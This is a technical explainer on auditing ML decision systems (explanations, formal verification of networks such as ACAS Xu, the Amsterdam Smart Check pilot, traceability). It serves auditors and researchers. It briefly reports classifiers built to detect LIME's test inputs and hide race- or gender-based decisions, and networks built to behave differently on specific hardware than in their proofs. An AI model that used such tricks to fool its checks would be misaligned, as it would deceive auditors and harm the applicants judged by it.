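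Small problems are also easy, however hard large ones are in theory. A model with 15 yes/no inputs has only 32,768 possible applicants, and a laptop can run the model on all of them. That is impossible with 200 inputs, but Ordyniak and colleagues point out that one can still find a small change by trying every set of inputs up to a given size. Trying every set of up to three inputs takes about 1.3 million runs of the model, while trying every set of exactly ten takes more than 22 million billion.

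R1 is an easy case because it treats its three inputs separately and only to within €50. If the applicant's recorded card debt was €6,000, there are 120 possible reductions in steps of €50. The lender can try them all on any kind of model, including a neural network, as long as the old version still runs and gives repeatable answers. However, R1 ignores combinations, so the applicant would not learn whether a slightly lower debt together with a slightly smaller loan would have been enough.

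Trying every step also fixes a weakness in the earlier check, which tested only whether a change €50 smaller would have worked. That test is enough for a linear model, because paying off more debt always moves the score in the same direction. But a more complicated model might approve her with €900 less debt, refuse her with €850 less, and approve her with €400 less. An auditor who tested only €850 would then wrongly accept €900 as the smallest change.

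The minimum change may also describe someone who could not exist. For example, a model might have approved a 20-year-old if her bank account had been open for 25 years. The lender can allow only realistic inputs, but then needs a way to recognise them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that if a complicated second model is used for this, the explanation can become as hard to compute as it would be for that second model. Even a simple tree can then lose its advantage. For R1, a short list of forbidden changes would probably be enough.

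### Explanations from a separate method

Many organisations train whatever model predicts best and use separate software to produce post-hoc explanations. LIME, a widely used method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model locally. It creates thousands of slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The software then shows the user the formula's weights as the reasons for the decision.

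An invented case shows how this can break R1. An applicant's estimated risk of default was six percentage points above the cut-off. Suppose the fitted formula adds 0.3 percentage points for each €100 of card debt. The lender therefore writes to tell her that she would need €2,000 less debt to remove the six points. But the model's estimate drops sharply once her debt is €900 lower, far enough for her to be approved. The formula may describe the average slope around her application quite well and still give the wrong answer for R1. An auditor could catch this mistake by running the model, but the applicant could not.

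Other methods use Shapley values from game theory, which average the difference an input makes over all combinations of the other inputs. Bassan and colleagues show that exact Shapley values are hard to compute for voting ensembles in general, so software often has to estimate them. Even with an exact value, the applicant wouldn't know how much less debt she needed.

Explanation methods also give conflicting results. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six of them on four real datasets and found that they often identified different inputs as most important. The data scientists interviewed for the study had no agreed way to decide which result to trust. A lender in a dispute could run several methods and show the ombudsman only the explanation that best supported its case.

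A dishonest lender could also design a model to mislead the explanation method. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender alone. LIME tests a model on artificial copies, which often look unlike real data, so the classifiers could detect many of the copies and switch to a harmless rule for them. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless rule. The attack also worked to some extent against SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, but less well. An auditor cannot rule out this kind of deception from the explanations alone, but has a good chance of noticing it if they can run the model on real past applications with the gender changed.

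Honest explanations can also mislead. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) warns that a system produces explanations for its wrong answers as readily as for its right ones, and that people tend to believe a machine's output. A language model's written reasoning is similarly limited as evidence. It is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer and, according to reports from late 2026, it is becoming weaker evidence.

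### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose a readable model for Smart Check partly so that people could examine it. The system was meant to pick out welfare applications for further investigation, a job that caseworkers did. Earlier Dutch systems had done serious harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that studied Smart Check with two other outlets, notes that the city preferred an explainable algorithm to more opaque alternatives.

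The algorithm was an explainable boosting machine, which builds an additive model from boosted trees. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged any score above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city released code and documents after a public records request. The journalists also received several versions of the model and could test how it scored invented welfare applicants.

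People without technical training could object to particular inputs too. The city presented the system to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, the council argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the developers removed variables that might discriminate. The council still wanted the project stopped, writing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A more readable model would not have addressed that objection.

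The tests for bias relied instead on investigators re-examining applications that the model had flagged, so that the city could count how many people in each group the model had flagged wrongly. In the first version, the model wrongly flagged 17.68% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.70% of Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants, at 39.60% against 33.33%. The city had to choose which measure to use as its definition of fairness, and it chose the first.

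It then changed the weight of groups in the training data, and the gap largely disappeared. In mid-2023 it tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Accounts of the pilot's other results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no parallel results to compare.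 The lack of a direct comparison weakens both sources' claims about performance.

The accounts agree that Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Pulitzer Center reports that the team would have liked about another year of testing. The city returned to the caseworkers' own process, which had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's earlier analysis.

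Smart Check's readable design let outsiders see which inputs it used and how they affected a score. The city found the bias only by comparing outcomes across groups, which it could also have done with an opaque model. The readable design also did not explain why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports could explain the excess flags, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. It found the new bias harder to explain.

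The outside check was limited because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city instead ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them totals. It also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, including its split of the data into training and test cases. The public record is out of date. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process.

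### Should high-stakes models be readable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be identical to that model and make it unnecessary. Rudin also argued that opaque models often have no advantage in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs, such as credit records. The pneumonia model described earlier supports the case for interpretable models, because researchers noticed its error about asthma when a rule-based version contained an explicit rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

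Kroll had taken a different view the year before, arguing that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough. An investigator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets its requirements in use. The investigator can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. If the organisation has no answers, Kroll would blame it for malpractice. Explaining a single decision may even distract from whether the system should be used at all. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans, and that pattern could fully explain each refusal, but Kroll thinks a proper review should have rejected the model because dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy.

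Smart Check supports much of this, since outcome data and an argument about purpose decided what happened to it. But Kroll's approach does little to meet R1. The refused applicant could learn who approved the cut-off, what they considered and how the model performs overall, and still not know whether €900 of card debt made the difference. To find out, she needs someone to run the model or work through it. A readable model has a practical advantage here, because an investigator with the five weights on paper can still recompute her score if the software no longer runs in 2026.

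Choosing a readable model often sacrifices little accuracy on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. In a 2025 paper, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But opaque models have improved. In the same year, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, clearly outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

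A lender could train an additive model and an opaque one on its own past loans and compare their errors, including those on self-employed applicants, because averages from other datasets can't show how the two models would compare on its loans. If the opaque model were more accurate by only a few tenths of a percentage point, the lender would have little reason to prefer it. If the gain were large, the lender might reasonably accept weaker explanations, but it should record the size of the gain and the name of whoever decided that it justified them.

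## How the choice of learning algorithm limits later tests of resilience

The lender's choice of model also affects how much anyone can later establish about the model's resilience. A stored model is a fixed function, so how it would treat a slightly altered application is a mathematical question, which has an exact answer for some kinds of model. But the lender can learn whether borrowers repay only by tracking loans, so nobody can prove R2b from the stored model alone. One can sometimes prove a narrower claim, for instance that misreporting an income by a few euros never turns an approval into a refusal.

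When testers cannot obtain a proof, they have to try a sample of altered applications. This can reveal failures, but finding none does not rule out failures among the applications they did not try.

### Linear models and single trees

Suppose a linear credit model uses three inputs, rescaled to similar ranges, with weights of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3. An applicant's score is 0.6 above the threshold for approval. If every input may change by up to ε, the worst case moves each one in the direction that lowers the score, which then falls by

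(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) × ε = 1.2ε

The score reaches the threshold when 1.2ε = 0.6, so ε = 0.5. If every input changes by less than 0.5, the decision cannot flip, and an auditor can confirm this with a calculator. For any linear model, this limit is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The guarantee does not cover larger changes, such as a change of 3 when the credit-bureau feed breaks and a rescaled income of 3 arrives as zero. The guarantee also does not show that the approval was sensible, since a model that approved everyone would be perfectly robust in this sense.

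For a single decision tree, the leaf-by-leaf search for the minimum change also works here, with distances instead of counts. For each leaf with the opposite decision, the search computes the furthest that any one input would have to move to reach that leaf. The smallest of these distances is the limit. Even with 1,000 leaves, this takes a computer a fraction of a second.

A decision tree that is easy to check may still not be robust. If it splits applicants at €2,000 of card debt, one extra euro can change a decision. The lender would at least know exactly which applicants were that close to the threshold.

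### Ensembles and neural networks

Combining trees makes it much harder to find an input that changes the model's decision, just as it makes explanations harder to find. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that this problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, though they used a solver to get exact answers for a practical ensemble.

Neural networks built from ReLU units, the max(0, z) units described earlier, are similar. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to try.

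The Reluplex solver looks for an input that would violate the property being checked. It starts with a method for linear problems and lets some units temporarily break the max(0, z) rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit, considering its on and off cases separately, only if the unit keeps needing repair. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often needed no splitting.

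Most leading tools now calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the property holds even at the worst end of the final range, that proves it. But the ranges can be too wide. A network that computes x − x through two separate units always outputs zero, but if x lies between 0 and 1, simple range calculations give −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5 for each half. The tools keep splitting until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

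### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a table of more than two gigabytes to turn sensor readings into advice, and engineers worried about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore compressed an early prototype into 45 neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

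Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the networks could behave wrongly between the tested points. They wrote down ten properties and checked them with their solver after training. The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. The same networks have since become a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which the table compares with those of 2017.

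| Property | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Held for 41 networks; 4 timed out | Holds for all 45 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | Violated by 35 of 36 | Violated by 39 of 45 |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Each held for all 42 tested | Each holds for 42 of 45 |
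| 7. With a large vertical separation, one network never advises a strong turn | Timed out | Violated |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after "weak left", one network advises only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated | Violated |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other specific situations, one network each | Held | Hold |

Three tools settled all 186 checks in 2026, within a limit of 116 seconds per check and mostly in a few seconds. One of the three proved Property 6 in 8.4 seconds, compared with about 50 hours for Reluplex. Better hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

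The networks passed 139 checks and failed 47. Of the failures, 39 concern property 2. Katz and colleagues reported that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. Six more come from applying properties 3 and 4 to three networks that the 2017 study had left out. The check of property 8, however, found a real discrepancy with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. An auditor needs the reasons for each exception as well as the solver's results, since an organisation could excuse a dangerous failure by calling the requirement too strict.

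The properties concern single pieces of advice, while safety depends on what happens as the aircraft keep moving and the advice changes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole loop of advice and movement. They started from situations in which the two aircraft were at the same height and within 500 feet horizontally, then worked backwards, second by second, to see whether aircraft following the system's advice could have got there from a safe distance. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, they found collisions. A developer could therefore prove useful properties of every network and still have an unsafe system.

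### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same stored network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding meant their results were not fully guaranteed.

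Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem occurs in practice. Working with image classifiers rather than ACAS Xu, they darkened a picture until a verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then searched near the boundary and found changed pictures, within the permitted limits, that the running network classified differently.

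Proving that the score stays some distance from the threshold would protect against ordinary rounding errors, but it might not be enough if the lender distrusts the model's supplier. According to Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, someone can design a network that behaves arbitrarily differently on a particular machine from the idealised network in the proof. An auditor should therefore ask which hardware and software the proof covers.

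Networks with few inputs allow a more complete remedy. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed rounding the ACAS Xu inputs to a grid before they reach the network. A tester can then run the actual implementation on every grid point, so rounding errors in the analysis cannot affect the result. However, rounding makes the system coarser, and the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with 100 values each make ten billion combinations, and a sixth would make a trillion.

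Verification tools also make mistakes. The 2026 competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but when a tool reports that a property holds, others usually have to trust it. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

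### Certifying an average

If a network is too large for a solver, one can instead certify an averaged version of it by a method called randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, no change smaller than this radius can alter the averaged answer:

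radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A standard normal variable falls below 1.28 about 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula works because a small shift in the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two answers, and a shift of length r lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The probability stays above one half as long as r is less than the radius.

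The method only requires running the model, so a lender could use it on a model whose supplier keeps the internals secret. But "length" here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 100 inputs each change by 0.064, the length reaches the full radius of 0.64, whereas the linear guarantee above allowed every input to change by nearly 0.5 at once.

The probability p is also an estimate. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 1.23. More noise can enlarge the radius, but it also makes applicants harder to tell apart. The certificate applies only to the averaged system, so a lender that ran the plain model instead to save time would have no guarantee.

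### Large language models

For most properties of large language models, testing is the only option. One difficulty is size, because language models are transformers, which are hard to verify even at a tiny scale. The 2026 competition included two image-classifying transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, each covering brightness changes of at most one step in 255. The benchmark's designers had already removed the easiest cases.

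A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases in the benchmark, but it had given ten incorrect results on other tasks. The benchmark's designers had removed cases with known violations, so it is poorly suited to detecting false proofs. We can't tell from the score alone whether ACT outperformed the other tools or reported false proofs.

The other difficulty is stating the property. An auditor can define a small change to an income, but there is no agreed list of all the ways to rephrase a question without changing its meaning. A property such as "gives no harmful advice" is even harder to express as a formula.

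Testing can still give useful evidence. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day. This estimate holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and an attacker will look for ones that don't.

Some guarantees are possible because they depend on ordinary software around the model. For example, a program can reject any reply that isn't in a required format, or deny the model access to the payment system. An auditor can check such controls without analysing the model.

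### Models that keep learning

All these methods for testing resilience need a fixed model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes offline maintenance of a deployed model from online learning, in which the model is updated while the system is running. With online learning, the model that made a decision may no longer exist an hour later, so a tester who finds a fault can't tell whether it was there when the decision was made.

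If the hypothetical lender updated its model after every application, it would produce 2.4 million versions in five years. Storing them all at ten megabytes each would take 24 terabytes, which is affordable, but somebody would also have to test them. If the lender updated the model once a night instead, it would produce about 1,800 versions and could save and test each one before using it.

The kind of model also affects whether the lender can check every update. A computer can recalculate the limit for a linear model almost instantly, so the lender could check each update automatically and reject any that failed. This would not be practical if each check took hours.

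A system can also change without any change to its weights. If a language model uses stored notes from earlier conversations to produce its answers, the saved state has to include those notes.

### Fallback, handover and recovery

Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues note in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) that in industrial settings the model is only a small part of the system. This helps with resilience because a system can often fail safely even if nobody can prove anything about its model.

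R2a, which forbids automatic refusals when the credit-bureau feed fails, is an example. Suppose the lender's software classifies the feed as current, out of date, missing or malformed, and the model returns an approval, a refusal or an error. Nine of the twelve combinations involve a faulty feed, and R2a holds if none of the nine leads to an automatic refusal. A tester can try them all in an afternoon with a dummy model. The result remains valid when the lender replaces the model, provided the surrounding software stays the same.

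The test assumes that the software detects the fault, which it may not do if the bureau sends zeros or old data. Detection therefore needs its own requirement, such as flagging any data more than 24 hours old. The lender can test this by replaying past feeds with faults added.

A requirement for handover to people should also specify how many cases they must be able to take over and how much time they get for each. The lender receives about 1,300 applications a day. If its staff can review 200 a day, a two-day outage creates 13 days of work. In the Tempe crash, the car's alert came far too late for the operator to use. For recovery, the lender could require that every delayed application has either a decision or a named reviewer within two working days after the feed returns.

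### Provable models or checked limits

One approach to resilience is to use only models simple enough that their properties can be proved. This can work for small networks with precisely stated properties, as ACAS Xu shows, and the tools are improving quickly. In 2022, Mattioli and colleagues described formal verification as still at an early stage of research. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though each property covered only specified changes to one image.

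The competition's new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, can also express requirements that compare two runs of the same network, which the old format could not. A lender would need this to prove that changing only an applicant's recorded gender never changes the decision.

Training an image classifier so that its resilience can be proved greatly lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs on which ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy. The table shows their results for the narrower network at each size of change to the image.

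| Largest change to each pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct, with proof that no such change alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

The loss may be much smaller for credit records, where simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

The alternative is to run a stronger model inside limits that simple, checked software enforces. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha called this using simplicity to control complexity. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a backup based on the older 747's. Bak and Tran also offer some support for limits. They could guarantee safety for a version of ACAS Xu with rounded inputs when they restricted the speed of the aircraft using it.

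The limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. The competition also included small text classifiers, whose designers suggest using verified models to screen inputs for larger language systems. Tools checked 1,080 requirements, each stating that a classifier must give the right answer for every point in a region around differently worded versions of a sentence, and only 418 held. The proofs also apply just to the numbers that represent a sentence and don't cover the separate language model that produces them.

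For limits to work, there must also be a safe alternative, and simple software must be able to recognise the danger. The lender has a safe alternative because it can hold an application for a day, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a person. Even for the lender, simple software can recognise a missing credit file but not a borrower who will default next year. The lender should therefore enforce R2a through the surrounding software whichever model it chooses. A linear model or a small tree would also let the lender prove how much input error each decision can tolerate, and the lender would lose little by choosing one if its accuracy on past loans is close to that of the stronger model.

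## Linking requirements to data, training, tests and changes

A proof or test result helps an investigator only if someone recorded which model it concerns and which requirement it supports. The invented lender might have an excellent test report from early 2024 and still be unable to show that it covers the model that refused the applicant that March. Trace links record these connections. They take little time to create during the work, but may be impossible to reconstruct two years later.

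### Links in ordinary software

Gotel and Finkelstein described two kinds of links in *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (1994), which drew on studies with more than 100 practitioners. One kind leads from a written requirement back to its origins, and the other leads forward to what developers build from it. They found that most problems attributed to poor traceability came from inadequate links to the origins. At the lender, for example, a developer might quickly find the test for R2b but never learn why the limit is 4%.

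According to *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022), an industrial experience report, links between requirements and tests show how much of the specification the tests cover, and links between code and tests help developers work out what a change will affect.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace requirements to code and tests, and back again. Tracing forward shows which required functions are missing, and tracing backward finds code that no requirement calls for and that might do something unexpected in flight. The subroutine that failed in the Ariane 5 loss had no use after lift-off, so a backward trace might have prompted someone to ask why it was still running.

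Machine learning removes the direct link in this chain between a requirement and the code that implements it. In a hand-written credit program, a reviewer can point to the line that refuses anyone with more than €6,000 of card debt. In a trained model, no single line of code or weight implements R2b, and the training code isn't specific to credit. The requirement therefore has to be traced through the data requirements, the data and the training run that shaped the model's behaviour to the resulting version. These links are weaker than a link to code because good data make the right behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it, so the chain depends more heavily on the tests at its end.

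The aviation industry is writing a separate standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE (2025), the European standards body, invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator that August, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE also planned supporting documents for June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

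### Evidence that links are worth their cost

The best evidence that trace links help developers comes from an experiment with 71 people (Mäder and Egyed, 2016, *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*). The participants repeated real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of them with trace links and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on their programming skills. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The experiment measured the benefit of having links, which a team has to weigh against the time it spends creating and updating them.

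In 2017, Rempel and Mäder measured the completeness of the links used in four development activities across 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. For three of these activities, projects with more complete links had significantly lower defect rates. This doesn't prove that the links prevented defects, because careful teams may both keep better links and write better code.

Both studies concern conventional software, and their figures may not apply to trained models. Links probably help an engineer find the dataset behind a fault, much as they help a programmer find the right function. But correcting the dataset and retraining may also change other behaviour, which makes the benefit harder to predict.

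Even when a regulator asks for traceability links, companies often keep poor ones. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of documents that medical device makers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, such as missing links, redundant links and links with unclear purposes. Rempel also notes that links gradually decay as software evolves. A company that fills in its table of links only once, for an approval, may have little usable evidence a few years later.

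### A complete chain in SMIRK

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here, that use is limited to a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the work into six stages and calls for 34 documents.

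A radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network judges from the camera image whether an object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage", built mainly around a second network, rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake hard for a traffic cone. One path through the safety case looks like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
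| Model requirement | Identify pedestrians when the radar puts an object less than four seconds from collision |
| Performance target | Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres |
| Data requirement | Include every type of pedestrian that may appear |
| Data | Eight simulated figures in 4,928 scenes; three figures for development, two for internal tests, three for final verification |
| Training run | Ten passes through the training data; an object counts as a pedestrian at a confidence of 0.448 or more |
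| Model test | 3.2% missed within 50 metres, with the safety cage on |
| System test | Braking began in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian; the car still hit the pedestrian in two |
| Argument | The tests support the claim that the model meets its requirements, which supports the claim about the whole component |

The two collisions don't contradict the system requirement, which makes braking mandatory but allows for some unavoidable collisions. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second.

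The safety case is public, so anyone can check its links for mistakes. One requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian at most once. The results tables use a looser limit, allowing two or more misses in up to 3% of sequences. With the safety cage on, the final figure was 2.3%. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met all its requirements, but it met this one only under the looser limit. Taking the test's limit directly from the text of the requirement would have prevented this mismatch.

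The average of 3.2% also hides a large difference between the pedestrian figures. Within 50 metres, the model missed 165 pedestrians without the safety cage and 2,927 with it. Nearly all the extra misses involved a construction worker, one of the three figures in the verification data. Across all distances, the cage raised the number of missed images from 54 to 2,600 for the worker and from 74 to 87 for the adult woman. As the three figures appear about equally often, the published numbers imply that SMIRK missed roughly 8% or 9% of workers within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. The development data contained no construction worker, so the cage may have rejected the unfamiliar work clothes. Borg and colleagues checked children separately against the limits, but not construction workers.

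The safety cage was needed because, without it, the model produced too many false detections to meet another requirement. A chain that links the cage to both requirements makes this trade-off visible.

The specification lists 20 data requirements, but the matrix that connects them to the model's requirements has columns for only 19. The missing requirement, which calls for both positive and negative examples, mattered in practice. Borg and colleagues found that the model needed pictures of a cylinder in its training data before it could tell pedestrians from simple shapes.

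Few developers publish enough for outsiders to find such errors. The chain in this case had 34 documents and still contained a wrong threshold that its reviewers overlooked, so an auditor should follow some links to the end and not just check that they exist.

### A table of links for the lender

The lender can keep its links in a table with one row for each requirement and model version. This invented extract covers the version in use in March 2024:

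| Requirement | Data version | Training run | Model version | Test result | Known gaps | Approver | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Loans v7 | 112 | 4.2, cut-off 25% | 200 of 200 answers correct to within €50 | Ignores combined changes | Head of credit risk | Test passed |
| R2a | Feed faults v3 | Not applicable: dummy model | Any | No automatic refusal in nine fault cases | Software doesn't recognise zeros as a fault | Head of operations | Waiver until 30 June; staff check the feed daily |
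| R2b | Loans v7 | 112 | 4.2, cut-off 25% | | No past loans from a recession | Head of credit risk | Cut-off memorandum, January 2024 |

The row for R2b has no test result, perhaps because someone tested version 4.1 and nobody repeated the test for 4.2. An investigator searching a folder of reports could easily mistake the older report for the current one, but the empty cell shows that a result is missing. The memorandum explains only the cut-off, so the investigator could ask the head of credit risk, who approved the version without a result.

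An empty cell works as a warning only if people mark deliberate blanks differently. In the row for R2a, "not applicable" means that the test used a dummy model and needed no training run. Borg and colleagues similarly labelled two performance requirements in their matrix as unrelated to the data.

A filled cell, however, shows only that someone entered something. Each test result should therefore link to the test itself, including the limit, the conditions, the cases and the program that ran them. R2b should have a result at a self-employed share of 30%, the edge of the promised range, because a result at 20% would leave part of that range untested.

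The lender can follow the links in the table in both directions. Starting from the log entry for the applicant's refusal, it can identify version 4.2, find the corresponding rows in the table, and trace the data and the approvers. If the lender discovers in 2025 that Loans v7 recorded 300 repaid loans as defaults, it can trace the error forward to training run 112, version 4.2 and the refusals issued using that version. The evidence for R1 would still be valid, because R1 concerns what the model would have decided, whether or not its training data was correct. The lender would need to recalculate any estimate for R2b based on those loans.

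Keeping the table takes little work at this scale. With quarterly retraining, three requirements produce 60 rows in five years. A short program can fill in the data version, run number and model version, and block the release of a model version while any cell is empty. People still have to write the known gaps and the reasons.

### Approvals and waivers

A waiver is recorded permission to go ahead despite a failed or missing test. Without one, an investigator who finds that a model was released despite a failed test can't tell whether anyone noticed the failure and weighed the risk.

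A useful waiver states the test it sets aside, the reason for it, what the approver knew, any temporary safeguard and an expiry date. The lender's waiver for R2a expires on 30 June. Without that date, the daily staff check could become permanent, or staff could stop doing it while the waiver still appeared to be in force.

People may resist putting their names to such records. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were highly reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions could stall a research project completely. They therefore removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. SMIRK's technical links connect the braking requirement to individual test runs, but they often don't identify the organisation that did the work. This was a reasonable compromise for a simulator. A lender that did the same would lose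 the links that accountability needs most, and Gotel and Finkelstein's findings suggest that organisations already maintain those links worst.

### Recovering links afterwards

Organisations that kept no links sometimes try to reconstruct them with software. The older methods compare the words in two documents and suggest a link if the wording is similar enough. Researchers judge these methods by recall, the share of true links that the software finds, and precision, the share of its suggestions that are right. Hayes, Dekhtyar and Sundaram proposed in 2006 counting a recall of at least 80% and a precision of at least 50% as excellent. For a project with 300 true links, software that just reached this standard would suggest 480 links, of which 240 would be wrong, and would miss 60 of the true links.

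People then have to check the suggested links, and they do not always do this well. In a 2010 experiment, Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and Hayes gave people sets of links to correct. Those who started with a poor set tended to improve it, but those who started with an accurate one often made it worse.

In 2025, Fuchß and colleagues reported that a method based on language models clearly outperformed earlier ones at linking requirements and documentation to code, but they thought it needed further improvement before practical use. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a current one would probably do better.

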